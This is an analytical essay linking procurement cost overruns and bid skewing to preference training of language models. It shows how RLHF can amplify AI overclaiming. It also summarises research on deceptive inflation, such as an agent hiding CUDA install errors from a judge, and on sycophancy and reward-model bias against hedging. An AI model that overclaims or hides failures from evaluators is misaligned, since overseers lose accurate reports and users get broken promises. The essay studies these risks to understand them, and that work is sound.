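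### Bid skewing

A contractor that spots a mistake in the buyer's quantities can profit from it without changing its total bid. This is called bid skewing. Bajari and colleagues illustrate it with a road job that Caltrans expects to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of pavement for pedestrians. After studying the plans, a contractor expects 30,000 tons and 7,000 square yards.

| | Caltrans's quantity | Contractor's forecast | Ordinary price | Skewed price |
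|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Pavement (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Total bid | | | $715,000 | $715,000 |
| Payment if the contractor is right | | | $813,000 | $833,000 |

The contractor raises its price for the item Caltrans has underestimated and lowers its price for the item Caltrans has overestimated. Its chance of winning stays the same, because Caltrans compares bids using its own quantities, but the contractor expects to receive $20,000 more. If it offered the pavement for nothing and charged $28.60 a ton for asphalt, it would gain $45,000.

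Caltrans can reject a bid whose prices look far too high or too low, and renegotiate the price of an item whose quantity overruns by more than 25%. Bajari and colleagues found little skewing in California. When a job used 10% more of an item than Caltrans had estimated, contractors had raised their price for it by only about 0.25%.

Even in the example, skewing accounts for only a small part of the overrun. The final payment exceeds the skewed bid by $118,000, but $98,000 of that would have occurred at ordinary prices because Caltrans got the quantities wrong. The contractor also told Caltrans nothing false. It knew more about the job than Caltrans did and put its high prices where Caltrans's method of comparing bids would not fully count them. A buyer that looked only at the size of the overrun would blame the contractor for what was mostly the buyer's mistake.

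### When the buyer benefits from an overrun

An overrun can be part of the cheapest way to buy something. *Optimal Cost Overruns* (Herweg and Schwarz, 2016) models a buyer that cannot credibly promise never to renegotiate, and shows that the buyer may do best to invite bids for a simple design and upgrade it after choosing a supplier.

Suppose a government wants a bridge, and two firms can build it. A third lane would be worth an extra 40 to the government. The winning firm is paid the other firm's bid, so each has a reason to bid the lowest amount it would accept. If the government and the winner later agree to add the third lane, they split the gain equally.

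| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of two lanes | 80 | 84 |
| Cost of three lanes | 100 | 112 |
| Gain from adding the third lane | 20 | 12 |
| Firm's half of the gain | 10 | 6 |
| Lowest acceptable bid for two lanes | 70 | 78 |

If the government asks for three lanes from the start, firm B bids 112, and firm A wins and receives 112. If it asks for two, both firms expect a profitable upgrade and lower their bids by their share of the gain. Firm A wins at 78. It then charges 30 to add the third lane, which covers its extra cost of 20 and its share of the gain, 10. The final price is 108, so the government gets the same bridge for 4 less, although its accounts show an overrun of 38%.

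The saving comes from stronger competition. Firm A's cost advantage over firm B is 12 on the wide bridge but only 4 on the narrow one, so firm A has less room to charge a high price when the two compete on the narrow design. The government and both firms expect the upgrade, so nobody is misled, even though both firms bid below the cost of the bridge described in the tender, as they would if they were lowballing.

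The model assumes that renegotiation costs nothing. In this example, every unit of adaptation cost raises the government's final price by one, so any cost above 4 outweighs the saving. At the lowest rate that Bajari and colleagues estimated for California, 7.5% of the winning bid, adaptation would cost about 6, and the government would do better to ask for three lanes at the start. The result also requires suppliers' costs to differ more on complex designs than on simple ones. Herweg and Schwarz find that a more complex initial design is worthwhile when there is a large enough risk that talks will break down and leave the buyer with the simple design.

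The ministry could still mislead parliament when seeking approval if it said that a three-lane bridge would cost 78, even though that figure had misled no bidder. Whether a low figure is misleading depends partly on who receives it and what they know about the changes to come.

### Separating error from deception

The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its original estimate, and researchers disagree about why. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that lies caused the overrun. Herweg and Schwarz attribute a large part of it to design changes, including a different use for the main hall and a new roof shape that raised the roof's cost by 65%. Both explanations could be right, since a promoter might win approval with a false estimate and the client might then ask for a more elaborate building. We can't tell from the size of the overrun how much each contributed.

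Comparing projects that face more and less competition for approval doesn't settle the question either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that American states receive most highway money by formula, while rail projects compete for grants or votes. In their North American data, roads overran by an average of 8.4% and rail lines by 40.8%. They suggest that road officials have less reason to understate costs, though they call this speculation. But competition would increase overruns even if every estimate were honest, because funders with more projects to choose from are more likely to pick ones whose costs were underestimated by mistake. Rail costs may also be harder to estimate.

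Records made before approval would be better evidence. If a planner privately estimated 140 but published 100, the planner concealed the higher estimate, whatever the project finally cost. If the two figures agreed, the planner might have been careless or unlucky, but did not lie about that estimate. Estimates for rejected projects would also help if someone later worked out what those projects would have cost. If estimates were accurate or too high on average for rejected projects but too low for approved ones, selection would be a likely cause. If promoters had understated costs across the whole pool, selection could not be the full explanation.

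A consistent pattern of overruns on unchanged work shows that the estimates were too low, although a single overrun doesn't prove that anyone lied or that the buyer lost money. The people who approved the projects needed to correct for low estimates whether the promoters were dishonest, were optimistic, or had won approval because their errors made their projects look cheap.

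## Treating preference training as a contest between claims

Preference training resembles a contest for public money in that several claims compete, a judge picks one before seeing the result, and the winner benefits. The table matches the parts of a tender for the database move to the parts of one training comparison.

| Tender | Preference training | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Competing contractors | Responses sampled from one model | The partial offer and the full promise |
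| Bid | The claim a response makes | Everything but the payment records, or the whole database by eight |
| Buyer | The human judge, and later the reward model | Someone comparing the two replies as they stood at six |
| Award of the contract | A higher reward, which makes similar responses more likely | The full promise wins the comparison |
| Cost overrun | A task that fails despite the claim | No payment records at eight |

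Tendering and preference training differ most in the effect of a win. A contractor that wins 62% of its tenders gets 62% of the contracts it bids for. In preference training, wins change the model that writes all the later responses, so a kind of response that wins 62% of its comparisons can end up as 94% of what the model writes.

### How training amplifies a preference

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to the chance of winning a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as:

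chance that A beats B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time. The formula also works in reverse, so a developer who knows how often A wins can calculate the gap:

reward gap = ln(chance that A wins / chance that A loses)

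Developers then train the model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. A number called beta sets its strength. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best solution makes each response's new probability proportional to:

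starting probability × exp(reward / beta)

With only two responses, this takes a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the starting probability of an overclaim, *q* its probability after training, and *g* its reward advantage over the honest response. Training maximises:

*q* × *g* − beta × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives:

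*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × exp(*g*/beta)

The overclaim's odds of winning a comparison are exp(*g*), and training multiplies its starting odds by exp(*g*) raised to the power 1/beta. When beta is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a slight preference produces a large change in behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job is infeasible and the model has two possible responses, an honest one that it gives 90% of the time and an overclaim that it gives 10% of the time. Judges prefer the overclaim to the honest response 65% of the time when they don't notice that it is an overclaim, but only 10% of the time when they do.

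If judges catch 5% of overclaims, the overclaim wins 0.95 × 65% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 62%, of comparisons. Those are odds of 1.65 to 1, which correspond to a reward gap of 0.5. With beta at 0.1, training multiplies the overclaim's starting odds of 1 to 9 by about 149, bringing them to 16.5 to 1. After training, the model overclaims 94% of the time.

| Overclaims that judges catch | Comparisons the overclaim wins | Reward gap | Overclaims after training |
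|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.62 | 98% |
| 5% | 62% | 0.50 | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.38 | 84% |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 | 36% |
| 27% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 40% | 43% | −0.28 | 0.7% |

Training leaves the rate of overclaiming unchanged when the overclaim wins exactly half its comparisons. If *U* is its win rate when judges don't notice it and *C* its win rate when they do, the break-even catch rate is:

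(*U* − 50%) / (*U* − *C*) = 15 / 55, or about 27%

If judges catch one overclaim in five, the model therefore still ends up overclaiming more than three times as often as before. If judges preferred an unnoticed overclaim only 55% of the time, the break-even rate would be lower, and catching one in nine would be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, prove a more general condition of this kind, in which the expected penalty for deception must exceed what the agent gains by misleading its evaluator.

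The catch rate determines whether overclaiming rises or falls, and beta affects how far it moves. At a 5% catch rate and a beta of 1, the model would end up overclaiming about 15% of the time instead of 94%. The final rate also depends on the starting probability. An overclaim that began at one response in a thousand would reach 13%, and one that the model never produced would stay at zero.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several responses to each request, and use the reward model to pick the best. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it is closer to an ordinary tender. If overclaims score higher by any margin, one will win whenever the model writes at least one. The chance of that rises with the number of responses, regardless of the size of the reward gap. A model that overclaims 10% of the time will do so at least once in 81% of batches of 16 responses.

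### What the example leaves out

The example assumes only two responses, a reward model that reproduces the judges' choices exactly, and training that reaches the best solution. Real training usually stops short of that solution, so 94% is a limit for these invented preferences, not a forecast. Real responses also differ in accuracy, length and tone, and any of these may affect a judge's choice more than the claim does.

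The problem can be worse when the model has more than two possible responses. Suppose half of its overclaims are obvious and judges catch 55% of them, while the other half are subtle and judges catch 5%. The average catch rate is 30%, which is above break-even. If the reward model doesn't distinguish the two kinds, overclaiming falls from 10% of responses to about 6%. If it does, and scores each kind by how often that kind beats the honest response, the obvious overclaims almost disappear but the subtle ones grow from 5% of responses to 89%. A high average catch rate therefore gives little protection when some overclaims are much harder to catch than others.

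In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, affects a model's agreement with a user's false beliefs. Their theorem also covers any other measurable feature of a response. They prove that training makes a feature more common exactly when, among the starting model's responses, that feature is positively correlated with the exponential weight in the formula above.

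When the drift penalty is strong, training increases or reduces a feature depending on how the average reward of responses with it compares to that of responses without it. A few near-certain rejections can outweigh many narrow wins, so training could reduce overclaims even if judges chose them in most comparisons. When the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring responses dominate, as the subtle overclaims did. Shapira and colleagues' theorem still assumes unlimited comparisons and complete optimisation.

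### When judges see only part of the work

The worked example took the judges' preferences as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an earlier theoretical paper, explains how such preferences can arise even if judges don't value confidence itself. It models a judge who sees only part of what an agent did, such as a log file, and estimates from that how good the work probably was. The judge tends to prefer whichever log suggests the better result. If the training method treats those choices as if the judge had seen everything, it rewards the agent for work that looks good to the judge.

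Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which work looks better than it is, and zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, and zero if it doesn't. They then compare the agent that training produces with the agent that would really serve the judge best, and name two ways in which the trained agent can go wrong:

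- Deceptive inflation means that the trained agent's work looks better to the judge than the best agent's work, and has a larger average overestimation error.
- Overjustification means that the trained agent's work is really worse than the best agent's, and has a smaller average underestimation error.

Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play might sweep the dirt under the sofa, which is deceptive inflation. The child might also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice the cleaning. This is overjustification, because it gives the parents accurate information but slows the work and interrupts their television.

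The main theorem applies when what happened fully determines the judge's view. If the best-looking behaviour differs from the behaviour that is really best, an agent trained to look best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any piece of work, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent value minus the true value. The trained agent has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best agent, so this difference is larger for the trained agent. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger, its underestimation error smaller, or both.

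In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can stop after the driver, try CUDA openly, or try it with a command that hides error messages. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 to the judge, and installing both is worth 11. A failed attempt is worth −4 if the log shows it and, in one version of the example, −5 if the agent hid it.

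A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. Suppose that the judge thinks these are equally likely and that CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

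An open attempt would serve the judge best, but training selects the agent that hides its errors. Although the judge is already suspicious, it still prefers an ambiguous log to a visible failure. Hiding errors would stop helping the agent only if the judge were more than 83% sure that such a log concealed a failure. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is how much worse a hidden failure is for the judge than a visible one.

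A more suspicious judge can cause a different problem. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the judge is 90% sure that an ambiguous log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the judge estimates its value at −4.4. The judge correctly estimates that an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, so training selects the attempt. This is overjustification, because the agent makes a bad attempt in the open when it should have stopped.

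In this example, stopping is the best choice whenever CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, yet training never selects it as long as success is possible. An attempt with hidden errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so on average it looks better than stopping. The agent also has no way to explain why it stopped, and Lang and colleagues leave out agents that tell the judge about their own results. A capability refusal could make stopping look better by giving the reason, provided the judge believed it, but an agent able to explain itself could also falsely claim to have finished the task.

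Judges can't always fix this by choosing differently, because when two outcomes look identical, no rule for comparing what they see can favor the better one. Lang and colleagues prove that if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Such a judge would know how often this agent's promises fail and discount them accordingly. But training keeps changing the agent, so the judge would have to keep updating the discount.

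These results assume an idealised judge who calculates expected values over everything that might have happened, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Their experiments used simulated judges and installation tasks as small as this one. The theorem shows the direction of the incentive when appearance and reality differ, but not how often or by how much they differ in practice.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, later extended the theory to other kinds of judge, including those who can see everything but lack the skill to evaluate it, such as someone checking a mathematical proof that is beyond them. They also describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

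*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from its own subject, which is mispredicting what will happen after the conversation ends. In the database example, partial observation affects the person judging a completion claim, while misprediction affects the person judging the full promise. Access to every log wouldn't fully prevent misprediction.

### Where a model differs from a bidder

A contractor with assets loses money when it underbids, but a model, like a contractor without assets, loses nothing when the payment records fail to appear. This strengthens the argument, because the only deterrent to overclaiming in training is whatever penalty the judges or developers impose.

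The model also doesn't need to intend anything. Emmons says that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately assumes only trial and error, so an agent can meet it without understanding what the judge believes. The argument therefore requires less than the claim that promoters lie to win funding. But for the same reason, we can learn little about models from evidence about motives, such as planners' admissions that they lowered forecasts. Training by trial and error can also reinforce only overclaims that the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas a contractor can think of a misleading bid that it has never tried.

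The argument is weaker still when the competing responses are samples from one model. Rival contractors make partly independent mistakes, and the winner's curse comes from the part of their errors that differs. Samples from one model share the same knowledge and the same gaps in it. If the model overlooks the missing key every time, every sample will promise the whole database, and the comparisons will contain no honest response for the overclaim to beat. The model will still be wrong, but selection won't have caused or worsened the error.

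An honest sample can also expose a dishonest one, because a judge in training reads both responses together. If one response offers only part of the work because the key is missing, the judge has a reason to doubt the one that promises all of it. This should raise the catch rate in comparisons that include an honest response. The employee who later uses the trained model will usually see only one reply and get no such warning.

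Shared knowledge doesn't entirely remove selection error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored better on a small test. The final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This shows that choosing among one model's own proposals can produce a substantial winner's curse, although the errors were in measured scores, not in the models' claims.

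Preference training doesn't push a model to correct for selection as a careful contractor does, because more cautious claims would win fewer comparisons. The judge therefore has to make the correction, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) attributes the winner's curse to evaluators who fail to do so.

If the judge doesn't correct for selection either, the reward model learns the uncorrected preference, and over-optimisation then selects for error a second time. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this second step as a winner's curse and notes that it can occur even when the learned model is highly accurate on its training data. Correcting for this afterwards is difficult. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, and none did better over whole runs than keeping the highest-scoring version.

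Finally, judges don't have to prefer the biggest promise, whereas a buyer's own rules may require it to accept the lowest bid. The 65% in the worked example was an assumption. If judges chose an unnoticed overclaim less than half the time, and a caught one even less often, training would make overclaiming rarer no matter how rarely they caught it.

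## Whether people favour those who claim they can

The worked example assumed that judges who don't notice an overclaim prefer it 65% of the time. Psychologists have studied a similar preference in people who take advice from human experts, and more recent research has examined how people react when a chatbot says it can't do something.

### Selling advice

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the two that examined why, confidence affected how knowledgeable an adviser seemed. Psychologists call using confidence to judge knowledge the confidence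 heuristic.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied how the preference affects advisers. In their first experiment, advisers competed to sell advice. In the second, they paired advisers with customers, so that nobody had a rival. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In the third experiment, advisers differed in quality, which gave customers something besides confidence to choose by, but competition still drove overconfidence.

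*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a news report on Moore's work reprinted by Crossing Wall Street, describes a game in which advisers guessed people's weights and buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not the guess. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on, except when buyers could only accept or reject a single adviser. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

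Preference training usually resembles the competitive version, because judges choose between replies. But human advisers can ignore what their customers want. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, found that advisers remained more overconfident than people making private judgements, even after the people they advised had punished them for it. The advisers were trying to look competent. A model is less able to ignore a penalty, because training changes the model directly. If judges did punish broken promises, the punishment might work better on models than on people.

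### When people can see who was right

Confident people often know more, so following them can be sensible. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) separated confidence from accuracy by inventing advisers and setting each quality independently. In the study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their faces. For the first five photographs, each participant's adviser was either always right or always wrong, and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each estimate, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $100.

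In a second experiment, with 377 people, one group received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The table shows how participants who could see the results rated the advisers' credibility on a five-point scale.

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
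| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence hurt advisers who were wrong and helped those who were right, though in the second experiment the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also moved their own estimates further towards an adviser who had been right, whether or not that adviser was confident.

A second group, which received no feedback, rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones (3.54 compared with 3.20). Whether the adviser was right or wrong made no difference to the ratings. Participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60% for an unsure one.

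The remaining group could earn at most two lottery tickets per photograph, and could buy feedback on each one for one ticket. They bought feedback on 32% of photographs when the adviser was unsure and 13% when the adviser was confident. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones among people who bought no feedback. Confidence had no effect on those who bought some, although they may have been more careful people to begin with.

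If a confident promise discourages checking, the boldest overclaims may also be among the least likely to be caught. The worked example leaves this out because it treats the share of overclaims that judges catch as fixed. A judge comparing two replies to a single request also lacks the record of past results that Sah and colleagues' participants built up over several photographs.

### Votes against refusals

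On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read replies from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, identifying refusals with a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of examples not used in its training.

Pasch separates ethical refusals from technical refusals, which correspond closely to capability refusals. For example, a model may say it can't give the current gold price because it has no access to live data. Pasch also identifies technical disclaimers, in which the model mentions a limitation but attempts the task anyway, such as predicting a football team's line-up while warning that it can't be sure.

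| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Capability refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch then adjusted for which models were competing, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the request. Capability refusals still won 21 percentage points less often than ordinary replies, while disclaimers won about 10 points less often. The partial offer in the database example is closer to a disclaimer, because the agent would still do most of the job. Users seem to penalise this kind of honesty much less than an outright refusal.

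But these votes don't show that users like false claims, because the preferred model may really have done the task. If one model says it can't translate a letter and the other translates it well, the user should prefer the translation. Adjusting for the models' general quality doesn't reveal whether a particular reply was correct. Pasch also acknowledges that the votes don't show why users preferred one reply to another.

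A cleaner test would use requests that neither model could fulfil. Researchers would pair an accurate refusal with a false claim of success, matched for length and tone, and ask judges which response they prefer without telling them which is true. For agents, researchers could show different judges the same work and change only what the agent said about it.

Studies would also need to include feasible requests and control how often the claims came true. Suppose a complete database move is worth 100 to the employee, a move without the payment records is worth 80, and a broken promise is worth nothing. Judges should choose the full promise only if agents keep it more than 80% of the time. Judges who still chose it when agents kept it half the time would show the bias that the argument depends on.

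### A false answer or no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closer to this test because they knew which answers were false. They showed 599 people in the United States a series of 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a true answer, a false answer or a refusal. Most groups saw two or four refusals, and the rest saw none. The refusals came either without an explanation or with a short one, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

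In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. On average, false answers scored about one and a half points higher than refusals on a five-point scale. Unexplained refusals scored just over 1.2. Adding an explanation raised the score to 1.91 when refusals were rare but only to 1.41 when they were frequent, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

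Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could teach a model to guess when it should decline. They point out that participants found false answers more satisfying than refusals, despite rating them less accurate than true ones. But the false answers still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for the true ones, so many people probably thought a false answer might well be right. It is reasonable to prefer a possible answer to none when a mistake has no consequences. All the questions also had known answers, so the AI was refusing feasible tasks. The experiment shows that people can prefer false answers to refusals when they only partly detect the falsehood, but not that they would choose an answer they knew to be false or reject a justified refusal so strongly.

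Participants who had seen the AI refuse requests rated it about as highly overall as those who had seen no refusals, except for people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the system that never refused. Preference training would miss this tolerance because it usually collects judgments of single replies, where refusals do badly. Refusing also did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate.

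### What judges believe about an agent's ability

A promise might also influence judges by making the agent seem more capable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about an agent's ability change the preferences they give. Participants saw 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both cars in a pair drove legally, but one drove faster and left less room for error. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

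The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they were extremely confident in. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well. If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed reliably from the people who had seen no introductory video, so we can't tell whether success made people bolder, failure made them more careful, or both.

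A labeller who has just watched an agent complete a difficult migration might therefore judge its next promise to finish a whole task more favourably. But Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs by showing them videos of the car driving, and a promise in words may be less convincing.

They trained a simulated agent to cross a grid with a cliff on one side, using preferences from a simulated labeller. The agent did worse when the labeller overestimated or underestimated its control. When half of the agent's moves were subject to random error, it scored −7.4 with a labeller that correctly assumed this and −8.5 with one that assumed perfect control. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 when the labeller assumed perfect control, but only 3.5 when the labeller assumed the high error rate. A developer who makes judges too sceptical may end up with an agent that avoids jobs it could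 do.

### Uncertainty that people accept

People don't always dislike uncertain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes research in which Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons gave people sports predictions. Some advisers expressed uncertainty as a probability, such as a 57% chance of a win, or a range for the final score. Participants rated confident advisers above those who lacked confidence, but they rated uncertain advice as highly as certain advice, and sometimes higher.

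An adviser can be confident in a 57% forecast, just as an agent can state firmly that it will move everything except the payment records. On this evidence, people would rate that partial offer lower if the agent sounded unsure of its own judgement than if it clearly stated what it couldn't do.

How people judge confidence also depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think more reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. They also found that advisers could seem more expert when their confidence varied between forecasts. A judge who sees one request at a time can't notice that an agent promises some jobs and declines others, so the agent may get no credit for being selective.

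Research on AI answers also offers some evidence that people respond well to measured confidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge statements before and after reading an AI's response. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses with medium confidence, and people were less likely to change sides after highly confident ones. This measures persuasion, which may differ from the approval that preference training rewards. But Wu and colleagues also cite work by Xu and colleagues in which appropriately expressed uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance. They cite work by Kim and colleagues, too, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on wrong suggestions.

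### How often judges need to see the outcome

Sah and colleagues' second experiment allows a rough estimate of when a confident falsehood stops paying. Without feedback, confidence raised an adviser's rating by 0.34 points. With free feedback, a confident adviser who was wrong scored 0.59 points below an unsure adviser who was also wrong, and 1.88 points below an unsure adviser who was right. If a share *s* of judges see the results, the gain and the loss balance when:

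(1 − *s*) × 0.34 = *s* × loss

This gives a break-even share of 37% against an unsure adviser who is wrong, and 15% against one who is right. The second case is closer to the partial offer, which turns out to be accurate. In practice, judges might have to see the outcome more often than this, because a single broken promise may damage credibility less than being wrong five times in a row, as the advisers in the experiment were.

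An agent that promises to finish the whole task has the greatest advantage when people judge it before seeing the outcome and the alternative is a bare refusal or a hesitant maybe. A firm, specific offer to do part of the task should reduce that advantage. An employee who later finds the payment records missing is likely to judge an agent that promised to move everything more harshly than one that gave a warning. But if checking takes an hour and the agent confidently reports that everything has moved, the employee may never check.

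## What reward models and trained models learn from human approval

A judge's dislike of caveats can change an agent's behaviour only if the reward model learns that dislike and training passes it on to the agent. Three experiments from 2024 examined parts of this process. One used a reward model to score confident and hedged wording, one measured how training changed models' stated confidence, and one checked whether trained models did better work or only won more approval. None involved an agent promising to finish a job, so their results are only indirect evidence about feasibility claims.

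### Plain, emphatic and hedged wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Some openings were plain ("It's"), some emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's") and some hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"). The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings stopped before naming a city, so accuracy can't explain the differences.

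The human comparisons behind the reward model show a much weaker pattern. Hedging words appeared in 5.02% of the texts that judges rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic words were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). When one text was hedged and the other was plain, judges chose the hedged one 9% less often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people dislike uncertainty but don't particularly like emphasis.

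The reward model seems to penalize hedging more than the judges did. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between its scores for plain and hedged openings would mean that the plain one wins 99.7% of comparisons. But the percentages above imply that judges chose about 47% of the hedged texts they saw. The contrast is rough, because a reward model trained on whole replies may give extreme scores to fragments. Still, the agent learns from the reward model's scores, so an exaggerated penalty would affect it more than the judges' mild preference would.

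The full promise to move the database by eight is a plain statement, the kind that scored highest, and it conveys confidence without emphasis. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people similar openings and asked whether they would rely on the answer, people relied on plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10%. If training encourages overclaiming, we should therefore expect it to appear as ordinary sentences that omit a caveat, and not necessarily as boasts.

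In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with complete answers. They tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the leader of a standard ranking at the time. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

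Developers had already trained the newer models not to favour long replies, and some now penalise length too heavily, but the penalty on hedging remained. Fein and colleagues also found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored agreement with the user higher in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. If an employee remarks that the database move should be easy, a reward model might therefore give the full promise a higher score.

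However, Fein and colleagues attached the same hedge to right and wrong answers in this test, so it carried no information. In the partial offer, the agent names the missing key and says what it will do instead. People respond better to a firm statement of limits than to a hesitant one, and a reward model trained on their choices might learn the same preference.

### Stated confidence before and after training

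In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a standard test of reward models and made two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the reply was good or bad.

Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training. They asked each version common-sense questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a range of scores before the training and mostly high scores after it.

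Their main experiment gave less clear results. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons with the starting model, partly because the model became more accurate.

The prompts in the ordinary training did not include requests for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to reward. In another version, Leng and colleagues requested a confidence score in a quarter of the single-question prompts and kept the same reward model. This time the error rose in nine of the 12 comparisons. The table gives Llama3-8B's results on the common-sense questions, answered without step-by-step reasoning.

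| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 72% | 0.21 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.58 |
| The same, with confidence scores requested | 77% | 0.22 | almost 100% | 0.51 |
| Calibrated reward modelling | 77% | 0.12 | 89% | 0.56 |
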